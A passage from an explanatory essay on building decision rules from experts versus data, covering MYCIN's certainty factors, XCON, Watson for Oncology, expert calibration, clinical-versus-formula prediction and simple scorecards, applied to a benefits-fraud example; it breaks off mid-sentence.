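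MYCIN starts with the question it has to answer and works back to the facts it needs, a method called backward chaining. To identify an organism, it collects every rule with a conclusion about the organism's identity, including RULE036, and tries them in turn. RULE036 requires the result of the dye test. If MYCIN doesn't have the result, finding it becomes a new goal, and the program looks for other rules that could supply it. If they can't, it asks the doctor. It then does the same for shape and oxygen. MYCIN doesn't apply the rule if a condition is false or if the doctor doesn't know the answer.

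The chain can have several links. In a consultation in Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, MYCIN asks whether the patient is a "compromised host", someone with weakened defences against infection. The doctor types WHY, and the program replies that the answer will help determine whether the patient is immunosuppressed. When the doctor types WHY again, it replies that this will in turn help determine whether the patient has received steroids. After a third WHY, it replies that steroids make *E. coli* and two similar bacteria more likely causes of the meningitis.

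The doctor answers no, and MYCIN concludes from this one answer, with complete certainty, that the patient has had no steroids. This saves a question, but if the doctor had a narrower idea of "compromised" than the person who wrote the rule, MYCIN could miss steroids that the patient has had.

#### Adding up uncertain evidence

The 0.6 in RULE036 is a certainty factor, a number from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Doctors can also attach certainty factors to their answers. MYCIN multiplies the lowest certainty factor among a rule's conditions by the rule's own factor. If the doctor is 0.8 sure that the organism grows without oxygen and certain of the other conditions, RULE036 contributes 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 to the certainty of its conclusion.

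When two rules with factors *X* and *Y* both support a conclusion, the combined factor is

*X* + *Y*(1 − *X*)

Two supporting rules with values of 0.6 and 0.5 therefore give 0.6 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.8. The first rule leaves 0.4 of doubt, and the second removes half of it. The order of the rules doesn't affect the total, which can't exceed 1.

Conflicting evidence caused more trouble. At first MYCIN added up the evidence for and against a conclusion and subtracted the second total from the first. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, another chapter by its developers, gives an example in which eight or nine supporting rules bring a conclusion to 0.999. A single opposing rule of 0.8 then reduces it to 0.199. MYCIN treated anything up to 0.2 as unknown, so one opposing rule could cancel all the supporting ones. From about 1977, the program divided the difference by 1 minus the smaller of the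 two totals. The example then gives 0.199/0.2, or more than 0.99, so the opposing rule has almost no effect.

The wording of a rule can also change the result. Suppose any of three findings suggests a disease with a certainty of 0.4, and a patient has all three. A single rule with the condition "A or B or C" gives 0.4. Three separate rules give 1 − 0.6³, or about 0.78, although the expert may have meant the same thing. MYCIN's developers knew about this and never changed it because they saw no clear need.

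### The objection that these numbers are not probabilities

A doctor who sees "0.8" next to a diagnosis will probably read it as an 80% chance. But under the formal definition that MYCIN's developers gave, a certainty factor measures how much the evidence changes the probability of a hypothesis. For evidence in favour of a hypothesis *h*, it is

(*P*(*h* given the evidence) − *P*(*h*)) / (1 − *P*(*h*))

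Adams shows in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors* that ranking hypotheses by certainty factor can put them in the wrong order. Suppose evidence raises the probability of one disease from 0.8 to 0.9 and of another from 0.2 to 0.8. The first disease's certainty factor is 0.1/0.2 = 0.5, and the second's is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. The second has the higher certainty factor even though the first is still more probable.

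The rule for combining factors also assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent. If a fever and a fast pulse both come from the same cause, two rules that use them will count some of the evidence twice. Adams found that an expert can't choose the factors freely either. If 1 patient in 11 has the disease and one finding has a factor of 0.7, a second finding that is independent of the first, both among all patients and among those with the disease, can't have a factor above about 0.04, because the probability of disease would then exceed 1. By the same calculation, 0.6 and 0.5 are impossible together however common the disease is, and an expert estimating one rule at a time can't be expected to notice these conflicts.

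MYCIN's developers accepted much of this and had found several of the same problems themselves. They replied that they had wanted a program that made good decisions, not a model of how doctors think or ought to think. Their main question was which organism was responsible, and there were many candidates, each with a low starting probability. When *P*(*h*) is close to zero, the formula above gives almost the same number as the probability itself. The developers also preferred to ask experts for one number per rule, because a sounder method would have needed two or more.

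That one number often included how harmful a mistake would be. *Pseudomonas*, for example, is a bacterium that often kills and resists most common antibiotics, so the rules gave it extra weight in burned patients. This may produce good prescriptions, but it makes the number hard to check, since nobody can tell how much of it reflects how common the infection is and how much reflects the danger of missing it.

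The developers' best evidence came from a 1979 experiment by William Clancey and Greg Cooper, who ran ten meningitis cases through MYCIN after rounding all of its certainty factors to coarser scales. On a two-step scale, for example, the only positive values were 0.5 and 1.

| Steps from 0 to 1 | Cases with a different list of organisms | Cases with a different treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 |
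| 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 9 | 3 |

With five steps, the treatment did not change in any of the ten cases. One antibiotic often works against several organisms, so MYCIN could be wrong about the organism and still recommend the right drug. Ten cases are few, but the result fits the program's structure, in which chains of reasoning were short and a single rule often settled a conclusion. MYCIN also did well in a blind evaluation by outside specialists. Adams thought the short chains and simple conclusions probably explained why the theoretical faults did so little damage, and warned that the faults might do more damage in other fields.

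Certainty factors seem to have been good enough for choosing among antibiotics, but that is no reason to trust them in a benefits office, where each false positive does harm and no single action covers several possibilities. They spread anyway, and the encyclopedia article *The Certainty-Factor Model* calls them the standard approach to uncertainty in rule-based systems. Edward Shortliffe, who designed MYCIN, later helped make the case for replacing them. His paper with Heckerman, *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, argues that belief networks, which represent the links between facts using ordinary probability theory, overcome many of the limitations of certainty factors.

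### Knowledge that never reaches the rule base

Experts can't always state what they know. Feigenbaum wrote that much of an expert's knowledge is private because the expert cannot share it, even if willing. He gave apprenticeships as evidence that textbooks leave this knowledge out. HMRC had the same difficulty when temporary staff took over its payroll checks.

Clancey discovered how much MYCIN's rules left out when he tried to use them to teach medical students. One rule is not to prescribe tetracycline to children under eight, but it doesn't include the reason, which is that the drug binds to growing bone and permanently discolours the teeth. Many of the gaps were not the engineers' fault. When Clancey and his colleagues asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians very often couldn't, or gave slow, tentative explanations that didn't seem to describe how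 they had reasoned.

A rule recorded without its reason works until an exception comes up. Suppose a rule withholds a drug from children under eight because it discolours their teeth. A doctor who knows this reason can see that discolouration might be acceptable if a child would otherwise die. A program that has only the age limit can't make that comparison, and a later engineer can't tell whether eight is a biological boundary or an approximation.

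Rare cases are a different problem, because the expert could explain them but nobody brings them up. If a condition affects one patient in 200, a random set of 100 cases has a 61% chance of containing no examples of it (0.995¹⁰⁰). With 150 more cases for testing, the chance is still 29%. PUFF's engineers reduced this risk by choosing their first 100 cases for variety, but that only helps with conditions somebody has already thought of.

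MYCIN's developers kept statistics on how often each rule applied and found that some never did. A few of these had mistakes in their conditions. Others covered unusual circumstances that the test cases didn't include, and the developers kept them because they believed much expertise lies in such rules. Deleting every unused rule would have removed the knowledge that is hardest to get.

### When experts disagree

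In February 1976, Jan Aikins, a member of the MYCIN project, emailed her colleagues about a conversation with Ken Vosti, a professor of infectious diseases at Stanford. Vosti had pointed out that even if Stanford's specialists could agree on the certainty factors, specialists on the East Coast probably wouldn't. Aikins added that the more precisely the team defined its numbers, the more disagreement it would invite.

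A vague number makes the disagreement less visible but doesn't remove it. If one expert uses 0.8 for "strongly suggests" and another uses 0.6, their rules will combine as if the first expert had better evidence. Victor Yu, who wrote the meningitis rules, set reference points for different strengths of evidence so that later doctors could use the same scale. Clancey supported a common scale but had doubts about Yu's smallest values, such as 0.05 and 0.1. Several weak signs might add up to a diagnosis even though a doctor who saw them all in one patient would find the combination absurd and start asking questions.

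Experts may also use the same word differently. One of MYCIN's questions was whether an earlier dose of a drug had been "adequate", and the answer was useful only if the doctor using the program and the author of the rule meant the same thing by that word. The program could display a clarification if the author had written one.

Software can find the simplest contradictions. A later set of tools based on MYCIN compared each new rule with existing rules about the same subject, and warned the expert if two had identical conditions but conflicting conclusions. It also looked for rules that made others redundant. But if one expert writes "high rent is suspicious" and another writes "high rent is normal in the city centre", a check for identical conditions will miss the conflict. The two experts need to discuss an actual claim from the city centre.

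### The bottleneck and the growing rule base

Feigenbaum called acquiring expert knowledge "the bottleneck problem" in building this kind of program, and the name remained in use. Computers were getting faster, and engineers could reuse the software that applied the rules (PUFF ran on a version of MYCIN without its infection rules), but they still had to get each new piece of knowledge from a busy expert.

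PUFF shows how much work this took when it went well. Its 55 rules took less than 50 hours of the specialist's time and less than 20 person-weeks of engineering. On average, each rule took under an hour of the specialist's time and up to two working days of an engineer's. At the same rate, a program with 6,200 rules would need more than 40 years of one engineer's work. This estimate is crude and leaves out changes to rules after the first version.

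Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), an American computer manufacturer, built a program that reached 6,200 rules. DEC's customers ordered VAX computers made of about 90 components, and somebody had to check that each order was complete and its parts would work together. DEC tried to write a conventional program for this and failed, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*. The company then brought in the computer scientist John McDermott, who wrote a rule-based program called R1, later known as XCON. *R1*, an early paper on it, explains that the program added missing parts to an order and drew diagrams of how everything should fit together. DEC's manufacturing staff began using it regularly in January 1980.

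By most measures, XCON was a success. According to Middlesex University's summary, it had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95–98% accuracy and saved an estimated $25 million a year. But DEC kept changing its products, so the rules had to change too. XCON had about 750 rules when DEC received it in 1980. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway et al., 1987) reports that it had grown to 6,200 rules, that about half of them changed every year, and that the system was becoming harder to change.

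Changing half of the 6,200 rules each year means changing 3,100, or about 12 every working day. Each change could affect other rules. The number of possible pairs grows from about 281,000 with 750 rules to about 19 million with 6,200. Most pairs never interact, but an engineer doesn't know in advance which ones do. MYCIN's developers at first believed that an expert could add a rule without looking at the others, but they gave up that belief when the system had only 500 rules.

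DEC responded by designing a new language, RIME, and rewriting XCON in it. Soloway and his co-authors were assessing whether this would make maintenance easier. This failure is easy to miss because the old program was still performing satisfactorily at that point, and a count of correct orders doesn't measure how long the next correction will take.

Another way around the bottleneck was to learn the rules from data. Feigenbaum's group built META-DENDRAL to find rules about how molecules break apart in a laboratory instrument. In some tests, it rediscovered rules that chemists had supplied, and it also found new ones for a family of molecules that chemists did not fully understand. This worked because the group had measurements from known molecules, and a field without good records would find it harder to avoid interviewing experts.

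### Watson for Oncology: one hospital's judgement, sold widely

IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended treatments for cancer patients. IBM engineers began training it in 2012 with doctors at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. IBM executives said the system's advice drew on data from real patients, according to The Daily Beast's *IBM Watson Supercomputer Suggested ‘Unsafe and Incorrect’ Cancer Treatments*.

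In July 2018 the medical news site STAT reported on internal IBM slides from the previous summer, in an article partly reproduced by the AI Incident Database. According to the slides, Watson's problems came largely from its training, which had used a small number of "synthetic" cases, meaning hypothetical patients. The recommendations were based on the expertise of a few specialists for each type of cancer, not on "guidelines or evidence".

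KFF Health News' *Supercomputer Watson Gave Erroneous And Unsafe Cancer Treatment Advice For Patients* reports that IBM's own medical specialists and its customers had found "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". One was for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding. According to DOTmed, a medical equipment news site, Watson suggested chemotherapy with bevacizumab, which can cause fatal bleeding and which doctors should not give to patients who are already bleeding severely.

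IBM told Fortune (2018) that the report was "not an accurate or timely representation". It said Watson now covered 13 cancers and 230 hospitals used its oncology and genomics products. According to Best Practice AI, IBM had also released 11 software updates in the past year and taken account of customer feedback and new evidence. Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed the unsafe recommendations came from system testing and did not involve actual patients. Advisory Board (2018) reports that the cancer center also said it had originally trained Watson on real patients' data and that IBM later decided to use synthetic cases.

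The hospital's answer is highly relevant to whether anyone was harmed, and Fortune reported that nobody was. It is less relevant to how the rule came about, and IBM's figure of 230 hospitals doesn't help explain that either, because it measures sales. The updates might have corrected the faults, but IBM's statement didn't include the comparison with guidelines or patients' outcomes needed to show this.

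Watson doesn't fit neatly under either expert or learned rules, because the software learned from examples that specialists wrote. When a specialist invents a patient and names the best treatment, the resulting data records the specialist's opinion. The patient has no later history, so that opinion can't be checked against what happened. Invented patients probably also have fewer missing tests and fewer other illnesses than real ones. A specialist might not think to write a case that combines lung cancer with severe bleeding, for example.

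Local practice can also become general advice this way. Suppose guidelines allow either of two treatments and the specialists in New York prefer the first, perhaps because their hospital has long experience with it or their patients can afford it. They mark it as the answer in every relevant case. The software cannot distinguish that preference from a medical finding, so a hospital in another country receives it as Watson's recommendation, even if the second treatment would suit its patients better. Vosti's warning about doctors on the East Coast applies more strongly here, because MYCIN's doctors could at least display the rule and disagree with it.

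### Safeguards to build in from the start

Most of these problems are cheaper to prevent during elicitation than to repair afterwards, when the experts have gone back to their jobs.

#### Several experts, asked separately

If the office interviews all its caseworkers together, the most senior will speak first and the others may adjust their answers. It should interview them separately and compare their answers before anyone discusses them.

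Suppose two caseworkers give high rent three points and a third gives it none. The average is two, which nobody proposed. With that average, a claim with high rent and a new bank account falls from five points to four and no longer gets a review. The office would do better to ask the third caseworker why, because averaging hides the reason. If that caseworker works in a city where nearly everybody's rent is high, the scorecard needs another condition.

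As with double coding, agreement between experts is weaker evidence when they share assumptions, which is a concern with the Dutch risk profile for checking student grants. At least one expert should come from outside the group.

#### A reason for every rule

Some of MYCIN's rules had fields for the author, the justification and the medical literature. One rule recommended combining ampicillin with chloramphenicol against a particular cause of meningitis. Its justification was that strains resistant to ampicillin had recently become more common, and that doctors should use both drugs until the laboratory had tested the organism. A later reader could tell from this what would make the rule out of date.

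Experts can give "experience" as the reason for a rule if that is the true reason. Physicians often couldn't explain their own rules, so requiring a reason for every rule would lead experts to invent some. When experts honestly answer "we have always done this", reviewers can see which rules most need checking against results.

#### An owner and a review date

Each rule needs an owner responsible for noticing when the facts behind it change, such as the level of resistance to ampicillin. Ownership should belong to a specific post rather than a person, because people leave. The review date should depend on how fast the subject changes. An annual review would come too late for many of XCON's rules, while a rule about children's teeth could wait for years.

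When the date passes without a review, the system should warn the rule's users. Automatically switching off a rule that prevents harm, as the tetracycline rule does, would be dangerous.

#### A defined "outside my knowledge" output

MYCIN could treat blood infections, meningitis and cystitis. If a doctor asked about pneumonia, the program displayed a warning that its knowledge base was incomplete and that it would treat any other infection like a blood infection. The warning was honest, but making no recommendation would have been safer.

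The benefits scorecard has the same fault without the warning. A claim scores zero whether all four signs are absent or all four fields are blank. A self-employed claimant with no regular monthly income can't get points for high rent, because there is nothing to compare the rent with. The office should list the types of claim that its caseworkers actually discussed and the facts that a score requires. A claim of any other type, or one missing those facts, should produce "outside my knowledge" and go to a person, without counting as either suspicious or safe.

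Staff will need time for these claims, so managers will be tempted to narrow the definition. Managers should instead count these claims every month. If their share rises from 2% to 10%, either the claims have changed or a data source has stopped working. The caseworkers will then have many new examples for the next interview.

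## How accurate expert rules are, compared with rules fitted to data

Agreement between experts is easy to measure, because it takes only two caseworkers and a pile of claims. Suppose each caseworker sorts the same 100 claims, picks 50 for review, and gives the same answer as the other on 80. That sounds impressive, but two people picking 50 claims at random would agree on about 50. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance,

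κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here kappa is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. Complete agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0.

The correction matters most when flags are rare. If each caseworker flags only five of the 100 claims and they have just one in common, they still agree on 92 claims. But chance alone would give 0.05² + 0.95² = 90.5% agreement, so kappa is only 0.16.

Kappa is calculated only from the caseworkers' answers, so it doesn't measure whether those answers are correct. Two caseworkers who both distrust shared addresses will agree about every hostel resident and may be wrong every time. Disagreement is more informative because it limits how accurate they can be on average. If two people give opposite answers on 20 of 100 claims, and each claim has one right answer, at least 20 of their 200 answers are wrong, so their average accuracy can't exceed 90%.

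### The blind test of MYCIN

Doctors often disagree about the right treatment, which makes a medical program hard to grade. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) therefore had specialists rate the program's prescriptions alongside those of physicians.

A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked chose ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital's records. Five infectious disease specialists on Stanford's faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student read the same written summaries that MYCIN received, and each prescribed drugs. MYCIN's prescription and the treatment the patient had actually received brought the total to ten per case. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one prescriber was a computer. A prescription counted as acceptable if it matched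 the evaluator's own choice or was a reasonable alternative.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases acceptable to at least five of eight evaluators | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 62.5% | 5 | 1 |
| Average of five faculty specialists | 55.5% | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
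| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

The evaluators disagreed so much that no prescriber could have come close to 100%, so MYCIN's 65% is a better result than it would seem without the physicians' scores for comparison. In one case, MYCIN recommended penicillin alone, as four of the evaluators had. The other four wanted a second drug as well and marked MYCIN's choice unacceptable.

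The last column uses the organism that doctors eventually identified, so it doesn't depend on opinion, but prescribing more drugs makes a good result more likely. The physicians who treated the patients never missed an organism, partly because they gave two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases. In six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough.

MYCIN beat the highest-rated specialist by two ratings out of 80, which is far too little to show that it was better. The result suggests that it prescribed about as well as Stanford's specialists on ten hard cases, using summaries that someone else had prepared. The test didn't measure whether MYCIN could gather the facts from a patient, or whether its advice would have changed anyone's recovery.

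### Scoring experts against known answers

The benefits office can test caseworkers' estimates against facts instead of other people's opinions by asking questions it can already answer. For example, it could ask what percentage of last year's claims with a new bank account were overpaid. Each caseworker gives a median, a lower value that they think the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, and an upper value that they think it has a 5% chance of exceeding. If a caseworker is well calibrated, the truth will fall between the lower and upper values for about 90% of the questions.

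*Expert Elicitation* describes the mathematician Roger Cooke's classical model, in which experts answer both the target questions, which existing data can't settle, and a set of calibration questions from their field with known answers. The model weights each expert by their answers to the calibration questions.

The three values divide the scale into four intervals, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Call these expected shares *p*ᵢ and the shares the analyst actually finds *s*ᵢ. The mismatch is

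*D* = Σ *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ)

The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck. For *N* questions, the analyst calculates it by comparing 2*ND* to a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

If the true answers to 20 questions fall 1, 9, 9 and 1 times in a caseworker's four intervals, *D* is zero and the score is 1. If they fall five times in each, the truth was outside the caseworker's 90% range ten times instead of the expected two, so *D* is about 0.51 and the score about 0.00014.

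An expert could score well on calibration by giving uselessly wide ranges, so the model also measures informativeness:

*I* = Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ/*r*ᵢ)

where *r*ᵢ is the share of the whole plausible range that each interval covers. On a scale from 0 to 100, answers of 5, 50 and 95 score zero, and answers of 40, 50 and 60 score about 1.15.

An expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score times their information score, and experts below a chosen calibration cutoff get no weight. Suppose three caseworkers have calibration scores of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.00014 and information scores of 1, 2 and 3. Even without a cutoff, their weights are about 71%, 29% and less than 0.1%. The third caseworker gives the narrowest ranges but gets almost no weight, because calibration scores vary far more than information scores.

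The analyst then averages the experts' whole probability distributions rather than the end points of their ranges. If one expert's range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the end points gives 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely.

#### Do the weights help?

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, tested performance weights on 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 calibration questions. For each study, they calculated the weights from about 80% of the questions and tested them on the rest, repeating this for many splits. Performance weights had a better combined score than equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies.

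That combined score is calibration multiplied by informativeness, the same product used to set the weights. On calibration alone, performance weights did slightly worse, averaging 0.43 against 0.54 for equal weights. A perfectly calibrated source would average 0.5, so neither is bad. Performance weights had the higher combined score because they gave narrower ranges. Narrower ranges help someone who needs a precise estimate, but an agency planning for the worst case might reasonably prefer wider ones.

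For single best estimates, averaging the experts' medians instead of combining their whole distributions is probably a bigger problem than the choice of weights. In one of the studies, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for *Salmonella*. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, but combining their distributions gave a median close to 200 with either equal or performance weights. Across all the studies, averaging medians produced errors 1.46 times as large as combining distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as combining them with performance weights. The second figure seems to use weights based on the same questions used to measure the errors, which would inflate it. Most of the improvement came from combining distributions with equal weights, which requires no calibration questions.

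Cooke and colleagues also tested whether the high scorers were just lucky by randomly shuffling answers among the members of each panel. The real panels differed from the shuffled ones far more than chance could explain, so some experts really were better at these questions. That doesn't prove they were better at the target questions, since a caseworker may remember last year's figures well and still be poor at predicting the effect of a new benefit. Good calibration questions also take time to find, and Hanea and Nane call the method "fairly demanding" in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*. For a scorecard with four warning signs, I expect most offices would get better value from asking experts for ranges and weighting them equally.

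### Judgement against formulas

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a book on whether experts or formulas make better predictions about people. Grove and Meehl distinguish the two methods in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. In the clinical method, a person thinks the case over informally, perhaps with colleagues. In the mechanical method, a fixed procedure such as an equation produces the answer.

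The caseworkers' scorecard is mechanical by this definition, even though every number in it came from their judgement. So this research is mostly evidence about whether caseworkers should decide claim by claim or follow a formula, and less about who should write the formula.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) is a meta-analysis of studies of human health and behaviour. Mechanical predictions, made by formula, were on average about 10% more accurate than clinical predictions, made by human judges. Depending on the analysis, mechanical predictions were substantially better in 33–47% of studies and clinical predictions in 6–16%. The judges' experience made no difference to the overall pattern. The average advantage is modest, and in many studies the two methods were about equally accurate, but a formula usually costs much less to apply.

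#### Equal weights

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes asked how good the formula has to be. His main example uses 111 psychology graduate students at the University of Oregon, whom the faculty rated in 1969, a few years after admission. The formulas used a test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college, all taken from the student's application.

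| Method | Correlation with later faculty ratings |
|---|---|
| Admissions committee's own ratings | 0.19 |
| Regression weights, tested on new students | 0.38 |
| Equal weights on the three facts | 0.48 |

The committee's figure is weak evidence because it covers only 23 students, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.24 to 0.56. All 23 had also impressed the committee enough to be admitted, which leaves less variation for its ratings to explain.

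It is more surprising that equal weights beat fitted ones. Regression chooses the weights that work best on the students it has seen, including their accidental quirks, and these don't recur in new students. Dawes suggests that a regression may need 15 or 20 cases per variable before its weights beat equal ones. Half of the Oregon sample gave about 18. The benefits office has 20,000 past investigations for a handful of warning signs, so this particular argument for equal weights doesn't apply to it. (Unrepresentative records are another matter, since collecting more of them doesn't remove the bias.)

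Equal weights lose little accuracy because different sets of positive weights tend to rank people similarly. With three unrelated variables on the same scale, a score that weights them 3, 2 and 1 has a correlation of 0.93 with one that weights them equally. The correlation is higher if the variables are positively related. *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* reports that even random weights with the right signs did better than human judges in a variety of situations.

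#### Replacing experts with models of themselves

Analysts can also fit a formula to an expert's past judgements instead of to outcomes, and then use it in the expert's place. Psychologists call this bootstrapping. In a study of 29 clinical psychologists who diagnosed patients from personality tests, the formula was more accurate than the psychologist it was based on for 26 of the 29.

The formula keeps the expert's usual policy and drops the day-to-day variation. Suppose a formula fitted to a caseworker's scores has a correlation of 0.8 with those scores and 0.5 with actual overpayments. If everything the formula leaves out is noise, the caseworker's scores have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 with overpayments.

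In one apparent exception, 43 bank loan officers had to say which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. They were right 74% of the time, and models of their judgments were right 72% of the time. But the form of the variables can evidently matter as much as the weights. Some of the financial ratios had very lopsided distributions, and when another researcher rescaled them, 72% of the models beat their loan officers.

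#### Why the expert loses with the same variables

Dawes argues that people are good at choosing and coding information but bad at combining it. For example, expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features of each biopsy, and then rated its overall severity. The ratings had almost no relationship with how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features the same doctors had recorded did predict survival.

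A crude formula that beats an expert still uses the expert's knowledge. Somebody had to know which features of a biopsy to look at, and that a higher value was a bad sign. For the benefits office, this suggests taking the warning signs from caseworkers but relying much less on the points they assign to each one.

### The rare decisive fact

Experts often reply that they notice things no formula includes. Meehl's own example was a man who goes to the cinema every week. A formula predicts that he will go this week too, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg will predict that he won't.

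Experts are right to overrule a formula when they know a decisive fact that it leaves out. This doesn't contradict Dawes's claim, which concerns comparisons in which the person and the formula have the same codable information. But people also overrule formulas when they have no such fact. Suppose a formula is right about 80% of claims and caseworkers overrule it on 100. In ten of these, they have found a decisive fact and the formula is wrong. In the other 90, they have only an impression, and the formula is right in 72. Overruling it corrects 28 mistakes and creates 72 new ones.

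Grove and colleagues found that clinical predictions did worse relative to formulas when interview data were available, even though interviews ought to be where decisive facts emerge. Caseworkers should still be allowed to override the formula, but they should have to write down the fact that justifies each override, and their decisions should be checked later to see how often they were right. A fact that keeps coming up can then be added to the formula.

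### Short scoring rules

Rules fitted to data can be simple. Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2017), in *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions*, built a scorecard for American judges who must decide whether to release defendants before trial or set bail. They had data on 165,000 cases of nonviolent offences. They fitted a logistic regression with two facts as inputs, rescaled the weights so that the largest was 10, and rounded them to whole numbers.

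| Age | Points | Past failures to appear in court | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–20 | 8 | None | 0 |
| 21–25 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| 26–30 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 31–50 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 51 or over | 0 | 4 or more | 10 |

A defendant with fewer than 10.5 points is released without bail. A 40-year-old with one past failure has eight points and is released, while a 22-year-old with the same history has 12 and must post bail.

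Judges had released 69% of defendants, and 13.3% of all defendants later failed to appear. The researchers estimated that the scorecard would release 84% with a failure rate of 13.6%, so only about half as many people would need bail. The scorecard did almost exactly as well as a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) that used 64 facts about each case. Part of the gain came from consistency, since some judges released more than 90% of defendants and others only half.

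This comparison is uncertain because nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Jung and colleagues estimated this from similar defendants who were released, but judges may have seen something that isn't in the records. To test how much this could matter, the researchers assumed a hidden trait that tripled the odds of release and could either triple the odds of failing to appear or cut them to a third. Their estimates typically changed by about one percentage point. This suggests that ordinary hidden differences between defendants wouldn't change the results much, though a rare, decisive fact could have a much stronger effect.

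They then tested short rules, with at most five features and whole-number weights from −3 to 3, on 22 public datasets. They measured AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. The short rules averaged 87% and random forests 92%, so the short rules put 13% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 8% for random forests.

A theorem in the paper helps explain why rough weights do so little damage. If shortening and rounding a rule add random noise to its scores, the new AUC is

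Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUC) / √(1 + γ))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and γ is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of scores within each group. With an original AUC of 92%, noise half as large as that variance reduces it to 87%, and noise equally large reduces it to 84%.

### Language models as stand-ins for experts

A language model can suggest warning signs and weights in seconds, but using it in place of expert interviews risks getting the expert's rule wrong. Kovalerchuk and Fegley (2025) find in *LLM Enhancement with Domain Expert Mental Model to Reduce LLM Hallucination* that when a model guesses a rule an expert has never written down, the guess can be wrong for nearly all of the cases the expert would accept, even when its overall error rate looks small.

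For example, suppose a proposal is described by ten yes-or-no conditions, which have 1,024 possible combinations. An expert approves it whenever the first seven conditions hold, which covers eight combinations. A language model guesses that all ten must hold, which covers one. The guess is wrong for only seven of the 1,024 combinations, or 0.7%, but it rejects seven of the eight that the expert would approve.

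They propose instead that the language model help draft the questions and the expert answer them. The method requires that improving any one factor never makes the decision worse. If an expert approves a proposal that meets only the third of three conditions, the program can infer approval for the three combinations that also meet one or both of the others, so it doesn't have to ask about them. Kovalerchuk had earlier used this kind of questioning to draw out a radiologist's rules for breast cancer, which could then be compared with rules mined from patient records. Such a comparison is useful even if it doesn't show which rules are more accurate, because each conflict gives the radiologist a specific case to explain.

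Expert rules can also improve a language model's diagnoses. Kovalerchuk and Fegley describe a 2026 study by Sarma and colleagues in which a language model diagnosed psychiatric conditions from written cases. On its own, the model found most of the true cases but produced far too many false positives. Adding experts' decision trees improved the results, mainly by reducing those false positives.

Anyone who wants to treat a language model as an expert could give it calibration questions, as in Cooke's method. The answers would have to be unpublished or newer than the model's training data, because otherwise a good score might only show that the training data included them.

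### Combining experts' decisions with recorded outcomes

Comparisons between experts and formulas usually score both against a recorded outcome, which may cover only part of what the experts are trying to judge. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers on a child-abuse hotline decide which calls to investigate. The county's model predicts whether authorities will remove the child from home. But a child can be at serious risk without needing removal, for instance if support for the family would be enough.

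De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, therefore used both the hotline workers' decisions and the recorded outcomes as labels. They first trained a model to predict the workers' decisions. When the model predicted a decision with at least 95% confidence, and that confidence didn't depend on just a few workers, they used the workers' decision as the label. They used the recorded outcome for all other cases.

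On 46,544 calls, the combined model was better than the outcome-only model at finding cases in which investigators later confirmed the allegations or offered services, and about as good at finding children whom authorities later removed. It had not been trained on confirmations or services, so its better results on them are fairly good evidence that the workers knew something that was missing from the removal records.

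The method assumes that experts who agree are right. In simulations with emergency patients, it achieved an AUC of about 0.86, compared with 0.80 when learning from outcomes alone, even though the simulated experts were unreliable about some patients. It also remained accurate when every expert wrongly turned away 80% of the women who needed priority, because their decisions about women were too inconsistent for the method to use them in place of outcomes. When every expert turned away every woman, the method treated their agreement as correct, and its AUC fell to 0.60, well below the 0.80 from ignoring the experts.

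## Rules learned from data: how missing and wrong records change the rule

The benefits office's learned rule comes from the records of 20,000 past investigations. An engineer chooses a family of possible rules, such as every logistic regression on the four warning signs, and a program searches that family for the rule with the smallest average error on the records. If record *i* holds the facts *x*ᵢ and the label *y*ᵢ, and there are *n* records, the program looks for the rule *f* that minimises

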